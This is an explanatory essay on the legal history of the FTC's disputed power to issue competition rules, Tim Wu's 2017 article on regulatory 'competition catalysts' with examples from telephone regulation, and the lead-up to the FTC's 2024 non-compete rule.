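# Tim Wu's "Antitrust via Rulemaking" and the FTC's power to write competition rules for technology markets

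## Competition law by case or by rule, and the FTC's disputed power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded by Congress in 1914, is the United States agency responsible for preventing unfair competition and the deception of consumers. It shares the enforcement of competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, with the Department of Justice. Both bodies have worked mostly by adjudication, which means making and applying law case by case, through lawsuits or, at the FTC, through trials inside the agency. Since 1962 the FTC has also claimed a power of rulemaking, which means adopting general rules in advance, normally after public notice and comment. Congress has settled that the FTC may write binding rules against deceiving consumers, but American lawyers have argued for more than fifty years over whether it may write them about competition.

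The dispute over the FTC's power matters particularly for technology companies. In *Antitrust Rulemaking* (2023), the administrative law scholar Thomas Merrill warned that one accepted competition rule would be a precedent for others, such as rules breaking up technology firms above a set level of dominance or turning them into common carriers, which must serve all comers. Supporters of rulemaking have wanted different things from it. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, wrote in 2017 about how regulators in general can use rules to start or strengthen competition in an industry. Rohit Chopra and Lina Khan made the specific case for FTC competition rules in 2020, and their argument depends on a short clause in the 1914 statute.

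### What a case decides and what a rule decides

The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest of the three main competition statutes, bans monopolization and agreements "in restraint of trade", and leaves judges to decide case by case what those words cover. In 1911, in the case that broke up Standard Oil, the Supreme Court read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. That decision led to the rule of reason, under which a court weighs a practice's harms and benefits to competition in each case. Many in Congress thought judges had taken control of competition policy from them and made it unpredictable. Katz, George and colleagues (2025), including Wu, trace the FTC's founding to that complaint in *General Rulemaking Grants and the Federal Trade Commission*. In 1914, Congress passed the Clayton Act, which outlawed specific business practices, and the FTC Act, which set up a commission to enforce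 a broad new standard.

A legislative rule is an agency rule that binds the public with the force of law. The best-known example is the octane rule of 1970, which required petrol stations to post on their pumps the octane number, a measure of how well a fuel resists engine knock. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule in *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973), and compared enforcing a rule with judging each case separately. Without a rule, FTC lawyers might have to prove in every case that a missing label was likely to harm consumers or competition, whereas under the rule the main question at trial is whether the pump carried the label.

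A rule also sets the standard in advance, whereas a court judges what a firm has already done, and its rivals learn the law when it loses. Before issuing a rule, the agency must publish its proposal and consider comments from anyone affected, while a court hears mainly from the parties. A rule applies to the whole industry at once, so no single defendant has to take on a costly new duty while its competitors carry on as before.

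Making competition law by case and making it by rule differ in degree. Judges have developed flat prohibitions over many cases, and firms often obey rulings against other firms. The D.C. Circuit also insisted that a firm accused under a rule must have some chance to show that its circumstances justify a waiver. But the firm largely loses the most important defence under the rule of reason, that its practice did more good than harm.

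### The words of 1914

Section 5 of the FTC Act made "unfair methods of competition in commerce" unlawful. Congress left the phrase open because a list of forbidden practices would soon have been out of date. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the phrase covers more than the Sherman and Clayton Acts do. Only the FTC enforces this prohibition. In 1938 Congress added a second offence, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which is the basis of the agency's consumer protection work.

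The procedure in Section 5 is entirely adjudicative. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a firm is breaking the law, they issue a complaint. An administrative law judge, who presides over agency trials, hears the evidence, and the Commission can then order the firm to cease and desist. Under the original Act, the order had no force until a federal appeals court agreed to enforce it.

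The 1914 Act mentions rules only in Section 6, under the heading "Additional powers of Commission", in a list that deals mostly with investigations and reports. Section 6(g) lets the Commission sort corporations into classes and "make rules and regulations" to carry out the Act. The clause neither limits these rules to procedure nor refers to binding the public, and Congress set no penalty in the Act for breaking a rule. Read alone, "rules and regulations" could include legislative rules, or it could mean only procedural rules, by which an agency runs its own business, and interpretive rules, which explain its view of the law and bind nobody.

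For nearly fifty years the FTC acted as if it had only the narrower power. It brought cases, and in the later 1920s it had a backlog of more than 260. A firm was in breach only once it was under an order, so competitors could face different standards. From 1919 the agency tried to address this with trade practice conferences, where officials and companies agreed on advisory rules for industries from artificial limbs to knit goods. Katz and colleagues report that some companies ignored these rules.

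In 1962 the FTC began issuing binding rules, which it called trade regulation rules. The first ones covered modest matters, such as the advertised size of sleeping bags and batteries sold as leakproof. Then in 1964, after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the Commission ordered health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements, and defended its authority at length under Section 6(g). Congress replaced that rule with a statute the next year. Merrill takes the episode as proof that Congress denied the power, but that is hard to reconcile with the statute, in which Congress declined to "affirm or deny" the FTC's claim to it.

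### The octane ruling

The octane rule brought the question before a court. The rule, published in the Federal Register (1971), treated failure to post octane numbers as both an unfair trade practice and an unfair method of competition, so the FTC was relying on both halves of Section 5. Two trade associations and 34 refining companies sued. The trial judge, Aubrey Robinson, noted that no other court had directly considered the issue. He held in 1972 that Section 6(g) covered only the agency's internal organization, practice and procedure.

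A unanimous panel of the appeals court reversed him the following year. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned from the text that Section 5 provides for adjudication but does not make it the only way to define the standard, and that Section 6(g) covers carrying out the whole Act, including Section 5. He also noted that the Supreme Court had upheld binding rules by the broadcasting and power regulators, among others, under similarly general wording. Only weeks earlier, it had held that a rule under such a statute was valid if "reasonably related" to the statute's purposes. Wright found the 1914 congressional debates too ambiguous to override the text, and thought that Congress's aim of quick administrative enforcement favoured rules.

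Two facts still counted against Wright's reading of Section 6(g). The FTC had not asserted the power for almost half a century, but Wright answered that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. He was more troubled that Congress had passed separate statutes letting the FTC make rules about particular goods, including wool, furs and flammable fabrics, which would have been unnecessary if Section 6(g) already gave it that power. He replied that legislators might have acted out of caution and a wish to avoid litigation, but admitted that the opposing view of the clause was "not implausible".

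Critics have never accepted the opinion. Truth on the Market's *National Petroleum Refiners v FTC* (2022) judges it longer, less rigorous and less convincing than the decision it overturned. Merrill objects that Wright reversed the usual presumption by looking for evidence that Congress had withheld the power, rather than evidence that Congress had granted it. The objection has force, because an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and Wright relied heavily on the benefits rulemaking had come to offer by the 1970s. Still, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1974, and only Justice Potter Stewart noted that he would have taken it. In 1983 a second appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, also agreed with Wright's reasoning.

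### What Congress did in 1975 and 1980

Congress was already rewriting the FTC Act while the refiners' case was in court. The first Senate bill included rulemaking provisions. Lewis Engman, the FTC's chairman, asked Senator Warren Magnuson to remove them because he expected to win in court, and the bill would have left the agency with less power than a victory would. Magnuson agreed and promised to put rulemaking back in the bill if the FTC lost.

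The House took the opposite position. Its committee said the effect of the 1973 ruling was "to recognize the FTC's authority" over both competition and deception. It considered notice and comment too weak a safeguard where facts were in dispute. Its bill would have repealed the rulemaking clause in Section 6(g) and let the FTC write only consumer protection rules.

House and Senate negotiators produced the Magnuson-Moss Act, which became law in January 1975. It added Section 18 to the FTC Act as the only authority for rules on unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Section 18 procedure is slower and more formal than ordinary notice and comment, and includes oral presentations and, where needed to resolve disputed facts, cross-examination. In return, the FTC gained stronger remedies for breaches of its consumer rules, including civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day, but nothing comparable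 for competition rules.

On competition, the negotiators dropped the House's repeal and added a saving clause. Under that clause, the restriction on consumer rules "shall not affect any authority of the Commission" to issue "rules (including interpretive rules), and general statements of policy" about unfair methods of competition. The negotiators also kept Section 6(g), except for matters now covered by Section 18, and preserved the rules the FTC had already made under it.

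Members of Congress disagreed about what they had preserved. Senator Philip Hart expected the FTC to start competition rulemaking promptly by ordinary notice and comment, and looked forward to comparing the results with those under Section 18. Representative James Broyhill, one of the negotiators, told the House he did not believe the FTC had any such authority, and said the octane opinion contained only "a passing reference" to it. He was wrong about the opinion, whose holding covers both offences in Section 5. Katz and colleagues add that he had earlier acknowledged the authority and supported repealing it, and they dismiss the speech as an attempt to create favourable evidence for later courts.

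The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 provides less partisan evidence on whether Section 6 lets the agency make binding rules. The Act required the FTC to give advance notice of any proposed "rule" and to analyse its effects. It defined a rule as one made under Section 6 or Section 18, excluding interpretive rules, policy statements and rules about internal management or procedure. If Section 6 never allowed legislative rules, those exclusions would leave hardly any Section 6 rules for the definition to cover. Congress must therefore have thought binding rules under Section 6 were at least possible, though it may have thought no more than that. Senator Wendell Ford said that the conference report left the FTC's authority over antitrust rules "an open question", and Senator John Danforth spoke of "whatever authority it may have".

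The FTC hardly tested its power to write competition rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Courts Split on Legality of the FTC's Non-Compete Rule* (2024), only one rule before 2024 had rested on the agency's competition authority alone, and the FTC never enforced it and later repealed it. The second such rule was the 2024 ban on most non-compete clauses, contract terms that bar a worker from joining or starting a rival business. Octane posting no longer depends on Section 6(g), because the FTC now enforces it through a rule under the Petroleum Marketing Practices Act.

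Merrill treats the FTC's long inactivity on competition rules as evidence that it lacks the power to write them. A difference in remedies is a more ordinary explanation for much of that inactivity. After 1975, violating a consumer rule carried penalties, while violating a competition rule did not. In 1978, the agency's staff considered a rule on product standards that excluded new competitors. They advised that Section 6(g) would support the rule but recommended Section 18 because its remedies were better. Staff lawyers who wanted trial experience also had reason to prefer cases to rules.

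### The missing penalty

The most ambitious argument against the 1973 ruling rests on how Congress drafted statutes in the early twentieth century. Merrill and Watts (2002), in *Agency Rules with the Force of Law*, contend that drafters followed a convention from the 1910s until at least 1946. If a statute imposed a sanction for breaking an agency's rules, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, its grant of rulemaking power covered legislative (binding) rules. Otherwise, the grant covered only procedural and interpretive rules. No appeals court had to rule on the point while the convention was in use, so no published opinion recorded it, and lawyers forgot it. Section 6(g) has no sanction attached, so on this view it never authorized binding rules.

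This account of 1914 fits the Act fairly well. The clause sits among powers to investigate and report, and it came from a House bill for a commission that could do little else. The power to adjudicate came from the Senate bill, which had no rulemaking clause, and the final Act combined the two. Merrill also points out that it would be odd to let an agency make binding rules when it needed a court to enforce its own orders. But he concedes that another reading is "logically possible", in which the FTC makes a rule under Section 6(g) and enforces it by bringing a case under Section 5, as was the plan for the octane rule.

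The convention's weakness is that it does not appear in the statute's text. Katz and colleagues call it a theory of mass amnesia. No statute, drafting guide or prominent judgment set it down, and nobody raised it in decades of Supreme Court litigation, even though it could have won cases.

The precedents support each side less than its advocates suggest. A table appended to Katz and colleagues' article lists signs of enforcement in the communications, natural gas and consumer credit statutes. Several of the Supreme Court decisions that Wright relied on arose under those statutes, so those decisions are compatible with the convention. But the table lists no such signs for the National Labor Relations Act. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a legislative rule under that Act's general grant of rulemaking power, and no justice questioned that power.

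### What the saving clause saved

Katz and colleagues consider the argument about 1914 largely irrelevant because Congress built the 1973 ruling into the Act in 1975. Lev Menand and Wu had already made the central textual argument in *On the FTC's Authority to Promulgate Trade Regulation Rules*: the word "rules" in Section 18 plainly includes legislative rules, and the saving clause that follows uses the same word. The phrase "including interpretive rules" would be pointless if Congress had meant only interpretive rules. Katz and colleagues add that Congress had no reason to remove consumer protection from Section 6(g) unless that clause already conferred the power to make legislative rules.

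Merrill answers that the saving clause mentions only interpretive rules and policy statements, and suggests that someone in Congress wanted to protect the government's merger guidelines. This is the least persuasive part of his case. The word "including" in the clause introduces an example, and he concedes in a footnote that the clause may cover other kinds of rules, such as procedural ones. He also writes that the negotiators rejected the FTC's request to keep its competition rulemaking power, although by his own account they removed the House language that would have ended that power.

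His argument from two other words, "any authority", is stronger. They preserve whatever power the FTC already had and do not grant one. The carve-out from Section 6(g) is similarly limited as evidence of approval, because Congress would have needed it to stop the FTC from using the 1973 ruling to avoid the new consumer procedures, whether or not legislators thought the ruling correct. The 1975 text therefore shows that Congress knew of the ruling and chose not to overturn it for competition. To treat that choice as approval, a court has to accept that legislators adopt a recent ruling when they leave it standing and draft new provisions to account for it. The 1980 definition makes that conclusion easier to reach but does not require it.

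A court ruling against the FTC's rulemaking power could also affect other agencies. Katz and colleagues found over ten thousand sections of federal regulations that cite general rulemaking grants, many of them in statutes with no clear sanction attached. Merrill and Watts acknowledged that reviving the convention so late would almost certainly upset the expectations of people who had relied on the later understanding, above all in food and drug regulation.

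## Wu's 2017 article: rules that start competition

Some agencies can write competition rules without relying on Section 6(g) or any clause like it. Since the late 1960s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies and broadcasters, has used its decisions and rules to bring new firms into the telephone business. Tim Wu's article is about this wider practice. Wu had government experience when he wrote it. His curriculum vitae (Wu, 2025) lists two years as a senior adviser at the FTC, a post with New York's attorney general, and two periods as a White House adviser on technology and competition, in 2016–17 and 2021–23.

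*Antitrust via Rulemaking* (Wu, 2017) starts from the problem of declining competition in the American economy, which had led to interest in regulation as an alternative to antitrust suits. In April 2016, President Obama issued an executive order on steps to increase competition, and Miller, Perez and colleagues (2016) at George Washington University published recommendations for carrying it out. Wu's article appeared in issue 16.1 of the Colorado Technology Law Journal, titled *Evaluating the First Principles of Information Technology*.

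Wu uses the term "competition catalyst" for a regulatory tool meant to start or strengthen competition in an industry. The term covers statutes about a single industry as well as agency rules. He offers a vocabulary for these tools, a basic theory of how they promote competition, and a classification of the main ones. He also tries to explain why some attempts to start competition worked and others failed, a task he calls "admittedly difficult." He thinks the industries and regulations are too complex for any such analysis to be definitive, but he finds patterns in the record and closes with rules of thumb for future regulators.

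### A job for many agencies

Wu thinks U.S. competition policy is based mainly on adjudication, and is perhaps unable to move beyond it. He proposes more "pro-competitive rulemaking by a broader variety of agencies". Rohit Chopra and Lina Khan later made a narrower proposal, that the FTC use its own disputed power to write competition rules.

Critics have sometimes treated the two as the same. In *American Precautionary Antitrust*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Portuese (2022) quotes Wu's sentence about a broader variety of agencies while attacking FTC rulemaking. The grouping is fair to the extent that Wu, Chopra and Khan all wanted more rules set in advance. But Portuese's main legal objection, that Congress never gave the FTC power to write competition rules, doesn't apply to most of Wu's proposal. The FCC acts under the communications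 statutes, so its authority doesn't depend on how Section 6(g) is read.

Portuese also objects on economic grounds that a flat rule stops useful conduct along with harmful conduct, because nobody weighs the benefits as a court does under the rule of reason. That could be true of any agency's rules, but the objection is stronger against a ban on a business practice than against a duty to open a market, such as the duty to let customers keep their phone numbers when they switch companies.

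### Opening the telephone network

Telephone regulation is one of the longest-running American examples of rules meant to create competition. Until the 1970s, policymakers treated the telephone business, which AT&T's Bell System dominated, as a natural monopoly, meaning an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025) review what happened when regulators tried to introduce competition. Both men worked at the FCC around 2000, when the arguments over how to do this were fiercest, and both later held senior posts at the FTC.

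One obstacle to new telephone companies was the network effect. A telephone is worth more to each customer when it reaches more people. Nuechterlein and Shelanski imagine a midwestern city in 1900 with two telephone companies whose lines do not connect, one with 80% of the lines and the other with 20%. Most new customers will choose the larger company, which makes it larger still. An interconnection rule removes this advantage by requiring the companies to carry each other's calls. Without such a rule, MCI's customers could have called only one another when it entered the long-distance business in the 1970s. Once the Bell System had to exchange calls with MCI, MCI's customers could reach almost everyone.

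The FCC also opened the equipment market. The *Carterfone* decision of 1968 eventually led to rules that made the Bell System accept other manufacturers' devices on its network (Cato Institute, 2012). Wu (2007), in *Wireless Carterfone*, called those rules "highly successful" and proposed the same for mobile networks, so that customers could attach any safe device. In its second Computer Inquiry, completed in 1980, the FCC tried to keep carriers from favouring their own data services. A large carrier could offer them only through a separate subsidiary and had to give independent providers access to its lines on equal terms.

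Antitrust enforcement continued alongside these rules. In 1984 the government's case against AT&T ended with its local telephone companies, the "Baby Bells", being split from the parent. The settlement also set rules for the local companies, which had to give equal access to all providers of complementary services and could not sell long-distance service.

### Keeping a telephone number

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was also supposed to bring competition to local service, where the Baby Bells still had monopolies. One of its simplest provisions dealt with a switching cost, which is a cost customers bear when they change suppliers.

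Before the Act, customers who changed local telephone company generally lost their number, because the network used its leading digits to identify which company's switch should receive a call. They could still call everyone, since the networks were interconnected, but they had to give their personal and business contacts the new number and would miss calls from anyone they forgot. The existing company could therefore charge somewhat more than a rival, or give somewhat worse service, before its customers thought it worth leaving.

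Congress required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched carriers, and the FCC worked out the details. The companies had to upgrade their networks to check which carrier served a number before sending a call there. The duty eventually covered moves between landline companies, between mobile companies, and between landline and mobile. The mobile companies resisted their part of it, but they lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2003 and began to comply that November, seven years after the FCC's first order.

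Nuechterlein and Shelanski consider number portability a significant success, with benefits to consumers that far outweighed its modest costs. Every company had to work harder to keep its customers, including those who never switched. They give no figures for prices or for how many people switched, so this is the judgement of two experienced officials. Their reasoning is strong, though. The rule removed a specific obstacle to switching that did customers no good, and it worked without the FCC having to set telephone prices or decide which companies deserved to grow.

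### Leasing the incumbent's network

Number portability did not lower the cost of building a network. A new landline company had to dig trenches and lay thousands of miles of wire before it could serve anyone, and it could not use the wire for anything else if the business failed. An established company with a million customers had already paid for its network and could add each new customer for very little. Outside the densest city centres, newcomers concluded that they could not win enough customers to pay for their own lines.

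The 1996 Act was meant to let newcomers share the established companies' economies of scale. A newcomer could lease parts of the existing local network ("unbundled network elements") at low regulated rates. A newcomer with a few thousand customers would pay about the same for each line as a company with millions.

The FCC had to decide which parts of their networks the Bell companies must lease and at what price. It interpreted the duty broadly in 1996, 1999 and 2003. The Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit repeatedly found that the FCC had not justified such extensive sharing, though in 2002 the Supreme Court upheld its method of setting prices. Justice Stephen Breyer objected on economic grounds in a separate opinion in 1999, shortly before Wu clerked for him. He wrote that meaningful competition was likely to emerge in the parts of the business that companies did not share.

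Nuechterlein and Shelanski make a similar criticism. They argue that the leasing rights weakened the incentive to invest on both sides, because established companies had to share what they built and newcomers could lease instead of building. Newcomers could also profit by reselling capacity on somebody else's wires without offering anything new. The rules brought years of litigation, and competition eventually came from mobile and cable companies with their own networks. The United States had about 16 mobile subscriptions per hundred people in 1996 and nearly three times as many five years later. Nearly all households had a landline in 1996, but about a quarter did in 2023.

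Wu had earlier given a different reason for the failure of the sharing rules. According to Fortune's *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu* (2010), he held that the Bell companies had subverted them. The magazine's critic agreed, but thought it hardly mattered, because internet calling and mobile phones were destroying the Bells' main business anyway. Verizon, a successor to the Baby Bells, had lost 2.5 million landline customers in the previous year, a drop of 8.6%.

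Both explanations can be true. A leasing duty depends on the established company cooperating with every order a rival places, and the company stands to lose a customer each time. Regulators have to supervise prices, repair times and technical standards for as long as the duty lasts. Number portability also makes a company help its customers leave, but a regulator can easily check whether the number has moved. *Carterfone* had a similar advantage, since a standard telephone jack clearly marks where the network ends and the customer's equipment begins.

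Mobile and cable companies built their own networks but still needed some of the 1996 Act's rules, which weakens their success as evidence against regulation. Their customers could call the Bells' customers because the law required interconnection, and could keep their old numbers because it required portability. The Act also overrode state laws that had reserved local telephone service for a single company, which allowed cable operators to compete. Nuechterlein and Shelanski accept the value of interconnection and portability, and criticize compulsory leasing instead.

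### When regulation displaces antitrust

Wu warned that a poorly designed regime may create no additional competition and, worse, "serve to insulate the industry from antitrust scrutiny". The leasing rules created almost no additional competition, and they led to *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court case that best shows how rules can insulate an industry in this way.

By then AT&T was trying to compete with Verizon in local service by leasing parts of Verizon's network. Trinko, a New York law firm that bought its local service from AT&T, sued Verizon under the Sherman Act, alleging that Verizon favoured its own service over rivals' when it gave access to local lines. Verizon described the question as whether antitrust law also required what the FCC required under the 1996 Act. The Court held that it did not and dismissed the claim.

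A clause in the 1996 Act preserved the antitrust laws, so the Court did not treat Verizon as immune from them. But antitrust law seldom requires a monopolist to help its competitors. Trinko's best precedent was *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Court had inferred that the company wanted to harm its rival, since it had abandoned an arrangement it once entered freely. Verizon had never chosen to lease out parts of its network. The Act had created what the Court called "something brand new", so the Court could infer little about Verizon's motives from its reluctance to lease.

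The justices declined to widen the *Aspen* exception to cover Verizon. One reason was that a regulator was already policing the conduct, so an antitrust suit would add little and might do harm if a court got it wrong. The FCC and New York's regulator had already acted on rivals' complaints. Verizon had agreed to pay $3 million to the Treasury and owed its competitors $10 million. A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses, so replacing antitrust with regulation can greatly reduce how much a company risks having to pay.

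Economides, an economist at New York University, argues that the Court drew the wrong inferences from *Aspen* and missed Verizon's reason for raising AT&T's costs. The 1996 Act threatened Verizon's monopoly over local service, and Verizon could defend that monopoly through its control of the lines AT&T had to lease. On this view, the sharing rules created a new opportunity for anticompetitive conduct, and the Court left regulators to deal with that conduct.

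*Trinko* alone is a limited example of the danger Wu describes. Without the 1996 Act, Verizon would probably have had no duty to lease its network, so its rivals did not clearly lose an antitrust claim they would otherwise have had. Portuese overstates the point when he reads Wu as acknowledging that regulation might annihilate antitrust because a company that obeys the rules is safe from antitrust claims. The plaintiff in *Trinko* accused Verizon of breaking the rules. The Court held that breaking them did not amount to an antitrust offence, but it did not create a general exemption for companies that comply.

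Later decisions gave regulated firms more protection from antitrust suits. Hurwitz's *Chevron and Administrative Antitrust, Redux* describes *Trinko* and *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) as holding "roughly that regulation displaces antitrust law". In *Credit Suisse*, the Court found that securities regulation barred an antitrust suit over the way banks sold newly issued shares. In 2009, the Court rejected a claim against another telephone company for a price squeeze, in which a firm charges its rivals a high wholesale price and its own customers a low retail price.

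The 1984 breakup of AT&T gives some idea of what could be lost under this approach. Regulators had already made the Bell System exchange calls with MCI, but the government's antitrust case went further and separated the local companies from the parent. Protection from antitrust suits can also outlast the regulation that justified it. Shelanski (2018) warned of gaps in enforcement when regulators withdraw from an industry, and argued that antitrust should then become stronger. A clause preserving antitrust law was not enough in the 1996 Act, so a legislator who wants both rules and lawsuits has to do more than add one.

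### The telephone record and technology companies

Large technology companies often have the same three advantages that the old telephone companies had. For each advantage, Nuechterlein and Shelanski ask whether the remedy from telephone regulation would work again, and they conclude that it depends on the market.

Network effects are strong in messaging and social media, but people can use several services at once, which few telephone customers of 1900 could afford to do. Someone with an iPhone can use both iMessage and WhatsApp. The FCC tried an interconnection rule for messaging in 2001, when it approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on the condition that AOL make its instant messaging work with competing services. It dropped the condition two years later, after finding that many people used more than one service and that AOL had not taken over the market. It also thought the condition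 might have discouraged AOL from launching more advanced features.

Nuechterlein and Shelanski think a similar rule for messaging today would be costly but conceivable, with encryption among the difficulties. They find it hard to imagine how such a rule would work between social networks, which differ in how they let users decide who sees what.

Data portability is the closest equivalent to keeping a telephone number. A rule might let people take their contacts or their history to a competing service. Nuechterlein and Shelanski are open to such rules where a few companies are firmly entrenched, but would first see whether pressure from regulators was enough. In 2018 several large technology companies set up the Data Transfer Project to move users' data between their services, though no law required it. The project is limited in scope. The comparison with telephone numbers is also imperfect,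 because a number works the same way on every network, while a history of preferences from one application may be of little use to another.

Nuechterlein and Shelanski are most sceptical of rules that would make a dominant company share its data with competitors, which they compare to the leasing of telephone lines. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge proposed such a rule in 2018 for companies with more than about a tenth of a market. A company would have to share more of its data as its market share grew, with personal identifiers removed. The case for such a rule depends largely on how quickly additional data stops being useful. A small company doesn't need the leader's data if it can collect enough of its own to make a good product. But if more data keeps improving the product even at enormous volumes, the leader's service may keep getting better simply because it has the most users.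 Nuechterlein and Shelanski think this feedback loop may be particularly strong in search and AI, but expect the answer to vary by market.

Their advice to be cautious about sharing rules rests largely on the arrival of mobile and cable networks, which made the Bells' copper wires obsolete. Regulators cannot count on similar new technology arriving in every market. Nuechterlein and Shelanski themselves describe Google's power in search as enduring, and cite a federal court's 2024 finding that competitors had gained little ground over the years, even though users could switch search engines with a click.

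## From the White House order to the defeat of the non-compete rule, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, proposed that the agency resume making competition rules, which it had not done for four decades. Chopra (2018) made the case in *Comment of Federal Trade Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, submitted to the agency's hearings on competition policy, and thanked Lina Khan, then a legal fellow in his office, for help with the drafting. Chopra and Khan (2020) repeated the argument in a law review article, *The Case for "Unfair Methods of Competition" Rulemaking*.

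### The case for FTC rules

Chopra argued that relying on lawsuits alone makes antitrust law unclear, expensive and closed to most of the people it affects. Under the rule of reason, a company that wants to know the law must piece it together from many judges' rulings on different facts. A case can easily take a decade. Cases also depend heavily on economists hired as expert witnesses, some of whom charge more than $1,300 an hour, and the cost can put the government and new companies at a disadvantage. People who are affected by a case but aren't parties to it can do little more than file a brief.

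Chopra thought rules would address all three complaints, since they give notice in advance, leave less to prove in each case and let anyone comment. The FTC could also use its power to collect confidential business data when writing them. Besides flat bans, he had in mind rules that might set a presumption or specify which practices are lawful.

Chopra suggested that rules would be most useful in two situations. The first is when the FTC has fought a practice many times without ending it. His example was pay-for-delay, in which a drug company settles a patent dispute by paying a rival to keep a cheaper generic version off the market. The FTC had published a study of such deals in 2002 and won cases against them, but companies kept changing the terms. The second is when private plaintiffs seldom sue. His example was the non-compete clause, since many employment contracts also send disputes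 to private arbitration and forbid workers to sue as a group. He said roughly 60 million workers were under non-competes. That is twice the FTC's later estimate, and his footnote cites a study of mandatory arbitration, so he may have mixed up the two contract terms.

The comment cites Tim Wu's 2017 article once, in a footnote, for the point that other agencies already make competition rules. It closes with a request to the public for examples of such rules and what made them succeed, which is close to the subject of Wu's article. Chopra and Khan relied on others when discussing the FTC's own powers. TechFreedom (2021), a technology policy think tank, lists four articles that their essay cites on those powers, none of them by Wu. One is by Justin Hurwitz, who notes that the essay cites his work throughout, though he had meant to describe where antitrust was heading, not to recommend it.

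### Wilson's objections

President Biden nominated Khan to the Commission in 2021. At her confirmation hearing that April, she said the FTC had "express authority in the statute" to make competition rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Enforcer to regulator FTC Dems eye antitrust rulemaking* (2021). "Express" overstated the case, because the statute's rulemaking clause leaves unclear whether the rules are binding. In June, Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, replied to the advocates of rulemaking in a speech, *Hey, I've Seen This One* (2021). She raised seven objections, several of them drawn from the history of transport regulation.

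Until Congress abolished them, the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airlines and the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railroads. A Senate inquiry in 1975 found that the airline board had kept fares higher than they needed to be. Railroad regulation cost consumers at least $500 million a year in 1960s dollars, according to one study. The railroad regulator refused to let two railroads cut their rate for carrying steel from Pittsburgh to Kentucky to match barges and trucks. Wilson cited this history in arguing against Wu, whom she named. Wu had advised regulators who separate two businesses to draw a clear line between obviously different products. Wilson doubted that any rule would stay that narrow, because the railroad regulator's powers had spread to trucks, barges and pipelines.

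The comparison is limited because both agencies controlled what companies could charge, which a ban on a contract term does not do. Wu had also praised the removal of some airline regulation. Wilson took her figure of $14.9 billion a year for the benefits of airline deregulation from his article, but criticized him for doubting that the gains had lasted.

Wilson's examples from the FTC itself are more telling. The agency's rule on clothing labels had missed several years of new care symbols. It also did not recognize wet cleaning, a competitor to dry cleaning, so shoppers did not know to ask for it. Wilson also cited a finding that the FTC takes more than five years on average to write a consumer protection rule. But those rules mostly go through the slower Section 18 procedure, which does not apply to competition rules. The non-compete rule took fifteen months from proposal to final text.

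Chopra had called rulemaking more democratic than lawsuits. Wilson thought it should be compared with legislation instead, because elected representatives, not three commissioners, should decide something as basic as the rules of competition. She also warned that another overreach by the FTC could lead Congress to move the agency's competition work to the Department of Justice. Congress had restrained the FTC after earlier bursts of rulemaking, and only weeks before her speech the Supreme Court had ruled unanimously that the FTC had exceeded its power to recover money from wrongdoers.

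Pierce (2023), an administrative law scholar, also considered rulemaking risky. He thought the FTC under Khan could pursue its aims faster and with less legal risk by combining tools it had long used.

### Wu in the White House

On 9 July 2021, the day after Wilson published her speech, Biden signed an executive order on competition. Wu, by then his special assistant for technology and competition policy, had worked on the order. Backman, in *The Antimonopoly Presidency*, counts 72 directives in it. Many went to agencies outside antitrust enforcement. The order also set up a White House Competition Council, which was to meet the president every six months so that cabinet secretaries would have to show what they had done.

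Wu explained his intentions in a public interview in April 2023, soon after leaving the government. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, published the transcript. He said the 2017 article "contains the seeds" of what became the Council. Many agencies already had legal powers to promote competition, but they hesitated to use them, partly because doing so angers the industries they regulate. When officials told Wu that a measure was like standing on a landmine, he would offer to stand on it for them. He credited the Obama administration with starting this work.

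Hearing aids were one of Wu's examples. A few companies dominated the market, and a pair might cost $3,000 with perhaps $500 worth of components. Buyers needed a prescription, which helped keep other manufacturers out. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration let shops sell some models over the counter, and Wu hoped that consumer electronics companies would start making them. He did not yet claim that this had lowered prices, saying, "We'll see how this works out." The rule did not depend on the FTC's disputed powers, because Congress had ordered it in a 2017 statute.

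There is little evidence that Wu's article influenced Khan's FTC, mainly Chopra's footnote. Wu himself linked the article to the Council. Backman, who thanks Wu for his input, treats FTC competition rules and White House coordination of other agencies as separate reforms, and cites the article for the use of regulatory powers outside antitrust.

Wu's job gave him a more direct way to influence the FTC. He described Khan's appointment as part of the White House plan, and the order encouraged the FTC to consider a rule against unfair non-competes. In the interview, he called non-competes a good example of a problem better handled by a rule than by a series of cases. He helped to put the White House behind the idea, but others had already brought it to the FTC. Chopra had suggested such a rule in 2018, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had petitioned for one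 with other groups in March 2019.

### The non-compete rule

The FTC first loosened its test for unfair methods of competition. Its policy since 2015 had been to apply something like the rule of reason. It withdrew that policy in 2021 and issued a new one in 2022. Under the new policy, conduct had to be unfair in character, for example coercive or exclusionary, and had to tend to harm competition, but the agency no longer had to show actual harm in the particular case.

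In January 2023 the FTC proposed to ban non-competes for nearly all workers and to cancel existing ones. It received more than 26,000 comments, over 25,000 of them in favour of a ban. On 23 April 2024 the commissioners voted three to two to adopt the final rule, which was to take effect on 4 September.

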